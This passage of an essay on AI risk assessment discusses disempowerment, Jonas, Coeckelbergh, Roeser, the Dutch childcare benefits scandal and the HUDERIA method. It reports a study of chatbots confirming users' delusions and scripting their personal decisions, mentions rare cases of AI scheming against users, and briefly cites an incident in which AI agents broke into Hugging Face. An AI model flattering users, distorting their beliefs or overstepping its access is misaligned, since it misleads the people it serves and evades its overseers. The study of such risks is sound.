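Many critics think the debate about existential risk draws attention away from harms AI already causes. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, found in a September 2024 search. They report bold but often unsubstantiated claims in these papers, and little interest in politics, infrastructure or the power of large technology companies. Critics they cite would rather spend the effort on problems such as monopolies and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups. One calls distant dangers "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have instead of the present ones. Tasioulas likewise wrote in 2022 that a focus on artificial general intelligence often distracts from more immediate questions about AI built for limited tasks.

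The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which no longer covers bias or privacy, gives these critics some support.

The idea of accumulative risk is the best reply. If surveillance, manipulation and concentrated power add up to an existential catastrophe, anyone who fears the catastrophe has a reason to act against them now. The charge of speculation has also weakened since Bareis and colleagues made their search, which predates both *Gradual Disempowerment* and the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

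This reply doesn't fully answer the critics, because people will not all lose power at the same time. A benefits claimant may already be unable to challenge a decision that an official made with software, while the official and the software company have more power than before. Someone who thinks only about humans and machines may overlook which people lose power first. Efforts to prevent disempowerment should therefore begin with people who already have little power.

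### Disempowerment in real conversations

Researchers can already study whether people are handing their judgement over to AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain list Anthropic as their affiliation, and the other two authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Claude models read and rated the conversations to protect users' privacy.

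The study defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Because a transcript rarely shows what somebody values, the researchers mainly rated each conversation's potential for disempowerment, from "none" to "severe", and separately looked for signs of actual disempowerment. The rates of severe potential below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

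| Type | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot confirms a user's delusion | About 1 in 1,300 conversations | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user trusts only the chatbot's moral judgement | About 1 in 2,100 | None detected |
| Action distortion | The user leaves many personal decisions to the chatbot | About 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

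The last column includes conversations with only moderate potential, so the figure for action distortion can be slightly higher than the rate of severe cases.

Mild potential was much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues estimate that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

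Users asked Claude questions such as "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?", and it gave them a verdict or a script. Some sent its messages to partners or relatives word for word and later regretted it. Cases in which an AI schemed against the user were rare.

In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, but not when they had adopted false beliefs, probably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Training a model only to please users might therefore encourage disempowerment. The researchers also tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which predict the answers people will like. On 360 artificial prompts, it neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged disempowering answers.

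Disempowerment potential in the rated conversations also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why. Claude may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems or to rate such conversations.

The study has other important limits. It covers one company's chatbot, and the company helped to carry it out. It treats each conversation separately, so it can't follow a person who becomes more dependent over several months. The ratings are also imprecise: over 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a "moderate" case could be rated "severe". People who regret a message may never tell the chatbot, so the rates in the last column are probably too low.

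The study's measurements overlap with the anthropological concern. Some users who complained about a message Claude had written said "it wasn't me". They were complaining, in their own words, about lost authorship, so an assessor can take the complaint seriously without overruling anyone's account of their own life.

Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment leaves out much of what an anthropological assessor would look for. They don't count a lost skill as disempowerment unless people need it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their values. Their example is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. By the same reasoning, a nurse who could no longer do triage without a program might not be disempowered as long as the program worked. The definition also barely covers relationships. If a husband asks Claude to write an apology and it expresses exactly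 what he feels, his action fits his values, but his wife may still wish he had written it himself.

The most important gap concerns power over society. Sharma and colleagues hold that a person can be empowered in any situation, including prison. This is a sensible assumption for a study of conversations, but it means a population could be free of situational disempowerment and still have no influence on how it is governed. They acknowledge that the process described in *Gradual Disempowerment* could occur with or without situational disempowerment.

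The measure can also overstate disempowerment. An immigrant who relies on a chatbot for every letter to her landlord and her children's school may look dependent in the transcripts. But if the letters convey what she means and get results, she has more control over her life than before.

### Safe, rich and without a say

Suppose that advanced AI has made everyone safe and rich. It runs the economy and the state better than people ever did, it will never fail or turn against anyone, and nobody is lonely or ill. People choose their meals and hobbies, but the AI makes every important decision. A risk assessor who lists only injuries and losses of income or health would have nothing to report.

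Tasioulas's humanistic ethics gives a way to say what is missing. It has three elements: many values, fair procedures and participation.

On his view, a good life includes achievement, understanding, friendship and play, and morality includes justice, charity and the common good. No single value, not even human rights or trustworthiness, can replace all the others. Friendship and play could survive in this world, and perhaps even improve, but people would have less scope for achievement. A woman could still learn the violin, but she couldn't found a school or reform a law, because the AI would already have decided which schools and laws there should be.

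Tasioulas also argues that some values have no common measure, so a choice can have several reasonable answers and no best one. Teaching may suit someone better than surgery, but there need not be one profession that is best for her. Similarly, if a town can afford either a concert hall or a swimming pool and neither is better overall, a more intelligent adviser can't find the right answer, because there isn't one. By choosing, the townspeople partly decide what kind of town they live in. An AI that chose for them would take away their say in this without making a better decision.

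His procedural argument against robot judges also applies to government. Citizens can demand that a human minister explain a decision and can vote her out if they dislike the explanation. Nobody could replace the AI, though it might explain its decisions more clearly than any minister.

His third element, participation, is the strongest objection to this world. Tasioulas imagines a government that puts a happiness drug in the water supply. People would feel wonderful, but on his account they would not be living well, because they had done nothing to bring the feeling about. In politics, taking part also affirms people's standing as free and equal members of a community. He adds that participation at work and in politics support each other, since people who reason together at work get practice for public debate. A society that lost both would therefore find it hard to recover either.

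Under rule by AI, each person would lose only a tiny amount of influence, since one vote among 50 million almost never changes an election. But voters together would completely lose their power to organise, persuade each other and remove a government. A sceptic may point to a poll, cited by Tasioulas, in which 51% of Europeans favoured replacing at least some of their members of parliament with AI. That result may show more disappointment with politicians than a wish to be governed by machines, and replacing some members would still leave voters with the rest.

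Someone who values only welfare, meaning how good people's lives feel, would say that nothing of value had been lost. Powerlessness would count against this world if it made people miserable, but the example assumes that it doesn't. Power would matter only as a means to happiness, which the AI would be better at providing.

For those who count satisfied preferences, an AI that governs in people's place causes a real loss if many of them want to govern themselves, and none if they don't care. But preferences can adapt. The grandchildren of the last voters might not want to vote simply because they had never seen anyone do it. Tasioulas objects that preferences shaped by oppressive circumstances can't be the final measure of what is good. Some preference theorists respond by counting only what people would want if they were well informed, but it is hard to say what that would be without some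 idea of what is worth wanting.

The welfare answer is stronger than it may seem to readers who are already safe and fairly rich. Today a child can die because her parents can't afford a doctor, and they might gladly give up their vote to save her. Tasioulas's pluralism shows that they would be giving up something valuable, but not that they would be wrong to do so. If self-government and a child's life have no common measure, there is no way to calculate which matters more.

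In practice, the choice would also involve uncertainty, which the example leaves out. If the AI had a 1% chance each year of ceasing to care for people, the chance of this happening at least once in a century would be about 63%, and people without power could do nothing about it. So even someone who cares only about welfare has a strong reason to keep human control unless the AI is almost perfectly reliable. Keeping control also preserves the choice, since people could still hand over power later but might never be able to take it back.

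It is also far from clear that people would have to give up their say in decisions to become safe and rich. An AI system could discover a cure while people still decided how to pay for it and whom to treat first. Kulveit and colleagues fear that competition would gradually push people out of such decisions anyway, but that is a reason for international agreements rather than for accepting the trade.

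The example still separates the two views if the AI is perfect and people do have to choose. A well-informed public might then vote to give up its power permanently, which would meet the 2025 statement's demand for public consent. Someone who counts only welfare or preferences would have no reason to object, but Tasioulas would. Anyone who accepts the philosopher Hans Jonas's claim that people have a duty to preserve humanity might also have a reason, depending on how much of human life that duty protects.

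## Jonas, Coeckelbergh and Roeser: what counts as a risk

Hans Jonas (1903–1993), a German-born Jewish philosopher who taught in New York, understood "humanity" as a way of living as well as a species, so a duty to preserve it rules out more than it would if the word meant only the species. Like Mark Coeckelbergh and Sabine Roeser after him, he brought an account of the human being into the concept of risk itself. An assessor who follows any of the three still looks for possible harms, but finds different ones and judges them differently.

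### A duty to keep human life going

Jonas (1972) argued in *Technology and Responsibility* that older ethics assumed human actions had a short reach. "Love thy neighbor", for example, concerns somebody who is alive now and close by. Fishermen could not empty the sea, and nobody blamed a person for the remote effects of a well-meant act. Modern technology, by contrast, has effects that spread across the planet, add up and are often irreversible. It can also alter people themselves, through drugs, electrodes in the brain or genetic engineering.

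Jonas therefore proposed a new imperative, that the effects of people's actions must be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He contrasted it with Kant's test of whether a person can will, without contradiction, that everyone act on the same principle. Sacrificing the existence of future generations for the happiness of people alive today involves no contradiction, so Kant's test can't rule it out. Jonas also addressed his imperative mainly to governments, because the danger comes from what whole societies do over time.

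The word "genuine" is important because, as Theis (2019) explains in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung*, Jonas thought ethics has to protect the integrity of the human essence, and not only physical survival. His examples include drugs that make schoolchildren want to learn and brain stimulation that makes people content whatever their lives are like. He thought such methods take away some of a person's dignity, even with consent and without side effects, because they turn responsible people into "programmed behavior systems". He would have had the same reason to reject a world in which AI kept everyone safe and rich but made every important decision, leaving people responsible for little.

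Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes Jonas's rule that "the existence or essence of man as a whole" must never become a stake in a gamble. This gives an assessor two lists, one of harms that people may weigh against benefits and one of outcomes that nobody may risk. What goes on the second list depends on the assessor's idea of the human being. Someone who thinks responsibility is essential to human life will include permanent disempowerment, while someone who cares only that some kind of intelligence continues may not even include human extinction.

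Jonas struggled to show why anyone should accept the duty. In 1972 he admitted that he was "stuck", because science had undermined the idea of an objective norm and religion no longer had enough authority to replace it. Seven years later, in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, he turned to metaphysics. He argued that living nature has purposes, that purposes bring values with them, and that it is therefore better for there to be something than nothing. Theis considers this foundation the theory's most problematic part. In *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, Bertrand Guillaume (2019) thinks Jonas relied on the possibility of a rational metaphysics without really establishing it. People can still accept the imperative because they want their descendants to live as free and responsible beings, but a widely shared wish is a weaker basis for an absolute prohibition.

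### The heuristics of fear

Jonas thought people could discover what they value by imagining its loss, and called this method of discovery the "heuristics of fear". Franzini Tibaldeo (2015), in *Heurystyka strachu*, summarises the idea as recognising what matters when we see that it is at stake. For example, a father might imagine his daughter at 30, unable to write to a bereaved friend without a chatbot. If the thought disturbs him, he may realise that he values the effort of finding the words, which he had never thought a person could lose.

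Jonas observed that everyday fear protects people from immediate dangers but fails with distant ones, especially when the beginnings look small and innocent. The assessor therefore has to imagine the later stages deliberately. This approach suits gradual disempowerment, in which each step may be convenient and nobody has a reason to be afraid until late in the process.

Jonas added the rule that when forecasts differ and the stakes are total, people should give priority to the bad forecast. He reasoned that the power to act has outgrown the power to foresee, so ignorance of the final consequences is itself a reason for restraint. Bertrand Guillaume contrasts this with the precautionary principle in environmental law, under which authorities take provisional measures and adjust them as the science improves. Jonas didn't expect the uncertainty to go away, and he considered the mere possibility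 of the worst outcomes enough to justify restraint.

Suppose one group of forecasters puts the chance that an AI project permanently ends human control at 1 in 10,000, and another puts it at 1 in 20. In an ordinary calculation, an assessor who trusts both equally might take the average, about 2.5%, multiply it by the severity and compare the result with the expected benefits. Under Jonas's rule, the assessor would stop the project without averaging the estimates, even if both groups had put the chance at 1 in 10,000.

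### Does the rule forbid too much?

Stopping a project can also be catastrophic. An AI system might detect an engineered virus in time to prevent a pandemic that would otherwise end civilisation. If a possible catastrophe is enough to rule out an option, Jonas's rule forbids both building the system and not building it. The assessor would then have to ask which catastrophe is more likely, a comparison the rule was supposed to make unnecessary. I think most readers would find this objection decisive against the unrestricted form of the rule.

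A narrower version of Jonas's rule still makes sense, one that forbids staking everything for something people can live without. According to the Claremont Review of Books, Jonas was attacking unlimited trust in technological progress and the belief that the human lot must improve at all costs. The rule applies to a company that risks the loss of human control for faster economic growth. A government that takes a similar risk to prevent extinction is in a different position, because refusing doesn't keep humanity safe either, so it needs the best probability estimates it can get.

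Even the narrow version can do serious harm. If a medical AI system would save 100,000 lives a year, delaying it by five years would mean 500,000 preventable deaths. That isn't a total loss in Jonas's sense, but a merely imagined danger is not a good enough reason to accept it. An assessor could require a plausible account of how the catastrophe would happen, much as AI developers write threat models before they set thresholds. This would bring some judgement of likelihood back into the rule. An assessor should also consider options between "build" and "never build", since a developer can often restrict access or delay the most dangerous capabilities.

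In *The Heuristics of Fear*, Jonas hoped that people would act on his warnings and so keep them from coming true. But if a government stops a project and no disaster follows, nobody can tell whether the warning prevented one or needlessly blocked a useful technology. The only fair way to judge the decision later is by the evidence available when the government made it.

It is also unclear who should apply the rule. Jonas pointed out that elected governments answer to present interests, and that "the non-existent has no lobby". But an official with the power to speak for future people could block almost anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. Bertrand Guillaume thinks it is still an open question how a democracy could put Jonas's principle into practice.

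### Coeckelbergh: exchanging one vulnerability for another

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, is more interested in everyday exposure to danger than in the end of humanity. In *Human Being @ Risk* (2013), he treats vulnerability as part of human existence. People have bodies that can be injured, they depend on one another, and they care about things they can lose. Risk is therefore also part of how people experience their lives, and an assessor who treats it only as an external quantity to measure and reduce will misunderstand it.

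Coeckelbergh argues that technology transforms vulnerabilities and never simply removes them. He directs this argument partly at transhumanists. A person whose mind ran on a computer would no longer risk heart failure, but would depend on hardware, electricity and whoever maintained them.

A standard assessment compares the rate of a given harm with and without a system. Coeckelbergh's assessor compares what people are exposed to and whom they depend on before and after the system is introduced, and asks which of these two whole patterns of vulnerability they would rather live with. In an invented example, an 84-year-old woman who lives alone gets an AI camera that detects falls. Before, she might have lain on the floor until her neighbour knocked in the morning. With the camera, help arrives within minutes, but she now depends on a network connection and on a company that may raise its prices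 or go bankrupt. She may also feel watched in her own kitchen, and the neighbour may stop checking on her.

A thorough risk assessor could list each of these. The bigger difference is that Coeckelbergh's assessor can find a vulnerability worth keeping, whereas in the expected-harm formula less exposure to harm is always better. People can be hurt by those they love, and could avoid that kind of hurt entirely only by ceasing to care. An AI companion that can't disappoint its user therefore removes a danger that is part of friendship.

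The idea is less useful for deciding how much a transformation matters. Smallpox vaccination replaced a common and deadly disease with a small risk of side effects. Saying only that people remained vulnerable would leave out one of the greatest improvements in human health. We have to compare the two patterns in size as well as in kind, which takes the ordinary tools of risk assessment. For the woman with the camera, it matters a great deal whether people of her age fall once a year or once in twenty years.

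### Emotions as evidence about values

Sabine Roeser, of Delft University of Technology, is concerned with how an assessor recognises what is at stake in the first place. Danielsen and Roeser (2025), in *Why emotions and works of art are pertinent...*, combine the work of two philosophers. Soran Reader held that central human values grow out of needs, which she defined as requirements without which our very being is at risk. Martha Nussbaum held that emotions are judgements about what we value. The combined account runs:

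human needs → human values → emotions

For example, people need attachments to others, so they value trust, and trusting someone feels different from being wary of them. Grief responds to the value of a relationship that has ended. An assessor who feels uneasy about a system can ask which value the unease responds to and which need lies behind that value.

Danielsen and Roeser reject the idea that leaving emotions out makes an assessment neutral. Cost-benefit studies often count quality-adjusted life years, which are years of life weighted by health, and the value assigned to each year can reverse the result. A safety measure that costs €40 million and gains 1,000 of these years passes if a year is valued at €50,000 and fails if it is valued at €30,000. Someone has to decide what a year of life is worth, because more careful calculation cannot settle it, and the calculation makes that decision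 harder to see.

They also make the stronger claim that AI systems can't reason according to human moral values because they have no needs. They answer the objection that an AI system needs data by comparing this to a car's need for fuel, which serves purposes that are ultimately human. If an advanced system pursued money or power as a means to its goals, these might function like needs, but they think the resulting values would not be moral.

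This claim is less secure than the one about assessors. A doctor can respond well to a kind of pain she has never felt, so recognising a need doesn't always require sharing it. Danielsen and Roeser could answer that she has felt other pains, but that doesn't prove a system without any needs must fail. Their advice to human assessors doesn't depend on this claim, since humans have needs and emotions.

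### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Their main example is a system that the Dutch tax authorities used against benefit fraud. Heikkila reports in Politico that the public learned in 2019 that the authorities had used a self-learning algorithm to create risk profiles of people claiming childcare benefits. Danielsen and Roeser date the origins of the scandal to around 2005 and write that families with dual citizenship and a non-Western background came under extra scrutiny. A family that had made a tiny mistake could end up on a blacklist and have to repay enormous sums that bore no relation to the mistake.

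There were tens of thousands of victims. One mother told Heikkila that the ordeal took nine years of her life. She became depressed, separated from her children's father, and at times had to send her little boy to school with a hole in his shoe. Other parents lost their children to the authorities. A parliamentary inquiry titled its report "Unprecedented Injustice", and the government fell in 2021. Many families were still waiting for compensation in 2025.

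Danielsen and Roeser object that the system used statistics to predict people's behaviour from past data, although people change, and to judge individuals by the group they belonged to, which reversed the presumption of innocence. They adapt a programmers' saying to "moral garbage in, moral garbage out". They argue that compassion could have alerted officials to what the demands were doing to innocent families.

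Such a system can look successful even when most of the families it flags are innocent. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that 5,000 of 500,000 families (1%) commit fraud. The system flags 4,000 of them, along with 9,900 (2%) of the 495,000 honest families, so about 71% of the flagged families are innocent. If the office counts only the money it recovers, demands on honest families can even improve its results.

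However, the example doesn't show that quantitative assessment can't detect injustice. The algorithm assessed the risk that families posed to the state. A risk assessment of the algorithm would have examined the danger it posed to families, and comparing its errors by nationality could have revealed the discrimination. The authorities measured the wrong risk. That was partly a failure of values, as Danielsen and Roeser say, but better measurement would have helped to correct it.

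The tax office also had staff who were capable of compassion, with needs and emotions like anyone else's, yet Danielsen and Roeser write that nobody in the government was responsive. They partly accept that this capacity is not enough when they call for employees with the integrity and courage to resist unethical orders. Such employees would also need the authority to suspend a repayment demand, and protection from their superiors when they used it.

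The lesson has been slow to take effect. In July 2024, DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reported that, according to the Dutch privacy watchdog, "very little has changed" since the inquiry. Two years later, a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to a headline in NL Times (2026).

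### An audio play about the end of the eye

Danielsen and Roeser suggest using works of art to bring out emotions before a technology has produced any victims. Their example is *The Invention and Conclusion of the Eye* (2017), an audio play by the Norwegian artist Toril Johannessen. A scientist called Mx is writing an encyclopedia article on the past and future of the eye with a language-learning model called Triple Star. When she tries to discuss something with it, the model repeats what she said earlier. Mx looks forward to "clear sight", in which technology will form images in the brain from numbers and statistics. Eyes will then wither away, everyone will see the same thing, and personal points of view will disappear.

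Mx is delighted by this, but a listener may find it eerie. Danielsen and Roeser think the fear of losing something central to being human can make listeners aware that they value having their own view. The play works much like Jonas's heuristics of fear, with an artist imagining the future.

Danielsen and Roeser collected no data from listeners, so their case for art rests on argument and their own interpretation of the play. A blind listener might welcome a technology for seeing without eyes and find the play's future less frightening than a sighted listener would. An assessor who wanted to use the play could ask both what they were afraid of losing or hoped to gain, and compare their answers with the existing list of harms. Artists can exaggerate, which may help people notice a value but makes a play poor evidence of what will happen.

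### When emotions mislead

The usual objection is that people judge probability badly when they rely on emotions. After a robotaxi kills a pedestrian, many people may fear robotaxis more than human drivers, even if human drivers kill twice as many people per kilometre. Officials who acted on that fear could ban the safer option.

Danielsen and Roeser accept that emotions can be biased, and they don't think every emotion should influence a decision, since racism and xenophobia also involve emotions. Their remedy is "emotional deliberation", critical reflection on emotions that also draws on emotions. For example, an official who distrusts applicants with foreign names should ask what prompts the distrust, and counter it with compassion and respect for each person's dignity.

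This answers the problem of bad values better than the problem of wrong probabilities, since compassion cannot reveal whether something happens once in 100 cases or once in 10,000. But Danielsen and Roeser describe emotions as evaluations of possibilities, so an assessor can use statistics to estimate how often robotaxis kill people and treat the public's anger as evidence of what is bad about those deaths. Some of the anger may remain once people know the figures, because they may object that no driver has to face the dead pedestrian's family, which is a genuine concern about responsibility.

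The division isn't perfect, because emotions also distort judgements of severity. One child with a name and a photograph can move people more than a thousand children in a table. The story of the hole in the boy's shoe shows what a debt can do to a family, but it would be just as moving if it had happened only once. Emotional deliberation therefore has to take the numbers into account. It also lacks a test of whether people have deliberated well. Two officials may reflect sincerely and still feel for different people, one for the accused families and the other for taxpayers who lose money to fraud.

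### What an assessor would do differently

Jonas changes the decision rule, Coeckelbergh changes what the assessor compares, and Danielsen and Roeser change what counts as evidence. How much these changes matter depends on the case. If a government proposed a new system for checking benefit claims, Jonas's rule would be of little use, because even a cruel benefits system doesn't threaten humanity as a whole. The rule would apply if states were about to hand most of their decisions to AI irreversibly.

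Coeckelbergh's assessor would compare a family's position under the old and new procedures. Under the old one, the family depends on a clerk who may be prejudiced, but it can ask for another clerk or appeal to the clerk's sympathy. With the new one, the family may escape that clerk's prejudice but face a profile that it can't see and that every office uses. A lower error rate could make the change worthwhile, but only if the family could challenge the profile.

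An assessor following Danielsen and Roeser would speak to families before the launch and ask officials to imagine answering the telephone when a mother calls about a demand she can't pay. A standard assessment may also include interviews, but usually to find harms to score. This assessor would also use them to question the scoring itself, for example by asking why the government's list has a figure for undetected fraud but none for a childhood spent in debt.

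## Assessment procedures that ask both kinds of question

A welfare office that adds a childhood spent in debt to its list of harms still has to decide how much that harm matters. Public bodies and researchers have proposed several procedures for making such decisions. The procedures differ mainly in whether assessors grade anthropological judgements, how early in the assessment they consider them, and who makes the final decision.

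### HUDERIA: grading effects on rights

HUDERIA is a method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, and grew out of the *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework*, a proposal that Britain's Alan Turing Institute submitted in September 2021. The first official version, *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), describes the procedure in general terms. *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) adds checklists and examples. HUDERIA is not legally binding, and governments and companies may use only parts of it or change the order.

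Suppose a national agency pays housing benefit to 200,000 households. It wants a program that flags suspicious claims and suspends payment until an official has checked them. All figures in this example are invented.

The agency starts with a context analysis, in which its team describes the program's purpose, its data, the role of officials and the people it may affect. The team then looks for conditions that make harm more likely. These may be in the area of use (a history of discrimination in benefit checks), the design (training data from old fraud investigations) or the deployment (officials without proper training). Next, the team works out which rights the program may affect and for whom, and makes a first estimate of severity and probability. If it finds no significant risk, it can stop there.

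At this point, the agency also decides provisionally whether to go ahead. It compares the benefits with the risks and separately considers whether the program is incompatible with human rights. If the agency finds the program incompatible, the project ends.

The Council of Europe provides "zero questions" to help with this decision. One is whether AI is appropriate to the problem, or whether existing methods would solve it better. The AI Act's Article 27 assessment does not include this question. If most suspicious claims come from people who misunderstood a form, the agency may only need a better form. The other zero questions are mostly about performance, data, fairness, staff and misuse, so an agency could answer them all without discussing what it means to treat claimants as suspects.

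The next stage, stakeholder engagement, is optional. The team identifies the people most at risk and those with the least influence over the system, and decides how to involve them. Team members also consider how their own backgrounds limit what they notice. For example, officials who have never claimed benefits may see a suspended payment as a two-week delay, while a claimant could tell them that the landlord sends a first warning after five days.

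In the risk and impact assessment, the team examines each effect more closely, using four variables:

- scale: how serious the harm is for those who suffer it;
- scope: how many people it affects, and for how long;
- reversibility: how far, and with how much effort, people can get back to where they were before;
- probability: how likely the harm is.

Severity combines scale, scope and reversibility. Suppose the program flags 10,000 households a year, 2,000 of them wrongly, and 40 of those 2,000 lose their homes because they can't pay the rent. The agency can repay the missing money within a month, but it can't give those 40 households their old homes back.

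The team also has to consider what share of each group the harm affects, as in the triage example. Households with irregular earnings, for instance, may face a much higher error rate than others. The Council of Europe notes that poorer people may be highly exposed to an AI model that allocates public benefits.

Some of its prompts concern more than one system. The team should consider, for example, whether other systems with similar functions add to the system's effect. A household that the housing agency flags might also come under suspicion at the tax office and lose its free school meals. Considering these combined effects comes closer than counting errors to the anthropological concern with how a technology changes a person's position in society.

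The team may then combine the variables. Suppose it grades each from 1 to 5, with 5 as the worst, and compares evictions with claimants no longer having an official to talk to.

| Effect | Scale | Scope | Irreversibility | Probability | Grades multiplied | Grades added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction after a wrongly stopped payment | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 25 | 12 |
| No official to talk to | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 100 | 14 |

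The missing conversation ranks as the bigger problem under both rules, by a factor of four if the team multiplies the scores. If the team lowers the missing conversation's scores for scale and irreversibility from 2 to 1, the two effects tie under both rules. Under a third rule, that any harm with a scale of 5 comes first, the evictions take priority. The choice between a 1 and a 2 for the missing conversation decides the ranking under the first two rules, and it is an anthropological judgement that the team cannot make from an error rate.

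The Council of Europe allows assessors to combine the variables using formulas, grids or purely qualitative procedures, and suggests that any method take into account both grave harms to a few people and milder harms to many. This flexibility is useful for countries with different laws, but it also means two agencies could agree on every fact and still rank the same harms differently.

The last stage is a mitigation plan. The agency should avoid a harm if it can, and otherwise reduce it, restore people to their earlier position or, as a last resort, compensate them. It could avoid most of the evictions by continuing to pay until an official has spoken to the claimant, which would also bring back the conversation. Retraining the program on better data would reduce the errors but not eliminate them. The team can then return to the zero questions. It should review the assessment for as long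 as the program is in use, because a change such as a rise in irregular work could make the old error rates useless.

HUDERIA thus combines a human rights account of what matters with the usual estimates of severity and probability, and puts the question of whether to use AI near the beginning. Its main weakness is that the Council of Europe leaves the choice of method to the authorities or the project team responsible for the system. The agency that hopes to save money therefore decides whether to consult claimants, how to combine the grades and whether to continue. Under HUDERIA, the Dutch tax authorities would have assessed their own fraud profiles. HUDERIA allows a government to give these decisions to an independent body but does not require it.

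### Testing models for human rights risks

The welfare agency would assess a complete system in its setting. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) proposes a way to measure part of the risk in the model itself. The evaluator chooses a task that could affect people's rights, designs measurements for it and then interprets the results for each right. The variables are nearly the same as in HUDERIA, but the evaluator measures only scale, scope and likelihood. Whether a harm can be undone depends on the organisation that uses the model, so the evaluator considers this only when interpreting the results.

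Raman and colleagues used news headlines as their test case. In a 2024 presidential debate, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. The researchers gave five language models articles about the claim from 14 news organisations and used 12 differently worded instructions to ask for headlines. Overall, 53.3% of the headlines explicitly corrected the claim, 28.2% did so implicitly and 18.5% did not correct it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 failed to correct it in 13.8% of its headlines and Llama 4 Maverick in 24.8%.

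The evaluators also checked how often the uncorrected headlines mentioned the people the claim was about. Claude's mentioned ethnicity most often (72.8%) and GPT-4o's least often (51.9%). Raman and colleagues conclude that Claude makes the error less often but increases its scope. Claude compares more favourably when all headlines are counted instead of only the failures. About 10% of its headlines both left the claim uncorrected and mentioned ethnicity (13.8% × 72.8%). Llama's share would be about 13% even if its uncorrected headlines mentioned ethnicity only as often as GPT-4o's. Small differences between models should also be treated with caution, because the automatic labelling agreed with human labels only 79% of the time.

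Inferring risks to rights from measurements takes a good deal of judgement. The models significantly strengthened an article's political slant in only 3% of cases and reversed it in 0.2%, yet Raman and colleagues rate the likelihood of a risk to freedom of thought as high, apparently because ethnicity appeared much more often in the models' output than in the original headlines. Someone else could rate it "medium" from the same results. Because the ratings come with reasons, readers can see where they disagree.

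They refuse to merge the results into a single score, and they warn against relying too much on their own numbers. Metrics may hide harms that are hard to quantify, such as slow psychological or cultural erosion, and may end up "privileging what is easy to measure over what is substantively meaningful". They also fear that companies could use such a test for public relations. That danger is real because the procedure is designed for companies to use on their own products. For example, a newspaper could choose the model with the best correction rate without ever discussing whether its editors should let a model write headlines.

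### Two levels of analysis

Farisco, Evers and Salles (2020), in *Towards Establishing Criteria for the Ethical Analysis of Artificial Intelligence*, separate the assessment into a practical and a theoretical level. The assessor must first clarify the main concepts, above all intelligence. At the practical level, the assessor examines AI's effects on areas such as healthcare, education and jobs. At the theoretical level, the assessor examines whether notions such as moral agency apply to AI, and how AI affects people's view of themselves.

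Biologists, on this account, describe intelligence as an organism's ability to solve problems flexibly to preserve itself. Needs drive the organism, and emotions attach value to what it encounters. AI researchers also speak of goals and flexible behaviour, but an AI system's goals don't come from needs. Roeser's argument about needs and values, in the previous section, is similar.

Farisco and colleagues use this to set a criterion for replacing people with AI. If doing a task ethically requires features that AI lacks, the assessor has to address that lack before considering replacement, however intelligent the system is. Their main examples are care for old people and young children. Empathy helps a carer notice needs that physical measurements don't show, as when a patient is afraid of a medicine he knows he should take. A robot can simulate empathy, but this raises the question of whether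 it deceives the people in its care.

The criterion is easy to apply to some of the housing agency's work. Checking whether two income figures match requires no empathy, while finding out why a frightened claimant has stopped opening her letters probably requires some. The agency could therefore automate the comparison and have an official contact claimants, without grading either consideration.

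One of Farisco and colleagues' two examples of a missing feature is now out of date. They wrote that AI could not "to date" make counterintuitive inferences, such as realising that someone who is crying may be happy. A current chatbot can suggest that explanation and several others, so an assessor has to recheck which features are missing. Their other example, emotional involvement, is less dated, because a better imitation of emotion doesn't establish that the system feels anything.

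Someone also has to decide which features are essential to a task before the criterion can be applied, and Farisco and colleagues don't say who. Nurses, patients and hospital managers could easily give different answers, and a manager with a staff shortage has a motive to keep the list of essential features short. It would make sense for the people who do the work and those who depend on it to draw up the list before anyone compares products.

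### Ethics readiness: different questions at different stages

De Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, proposes matching the type of ethics to the technology's maturity. Ethicists who assess a new technology too early have to speculate about its effects, while those who wait may find that it is too late to change it.

Outcomes-oriented ethics examines a technology's consequences, which for AI include effects on privacy and the loss of skills. Meaning-oriented ethics examines the hopes and assumptions behind a technology, who shapes them, and how concepts such as autonomy and control change. It is close to the anthropological framework, though it also covers questions of power that don't require an account of the human being. De Jong treats outcomes-oriented and meaning-oriented ethics as ends of a spectrum, with mixed methods in between.

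The timetable uses technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that NASA developed.

| Readiness level | State of the technology | Suitable ethics |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Research and proof of concept | Mainly meaning-oriented |
| 4–6 | Tests and prototypes | Both, with growing attention to outcomes |
| 7–9 | Demonstration in real settings, then deployment | Mainly outcomes-oriented |

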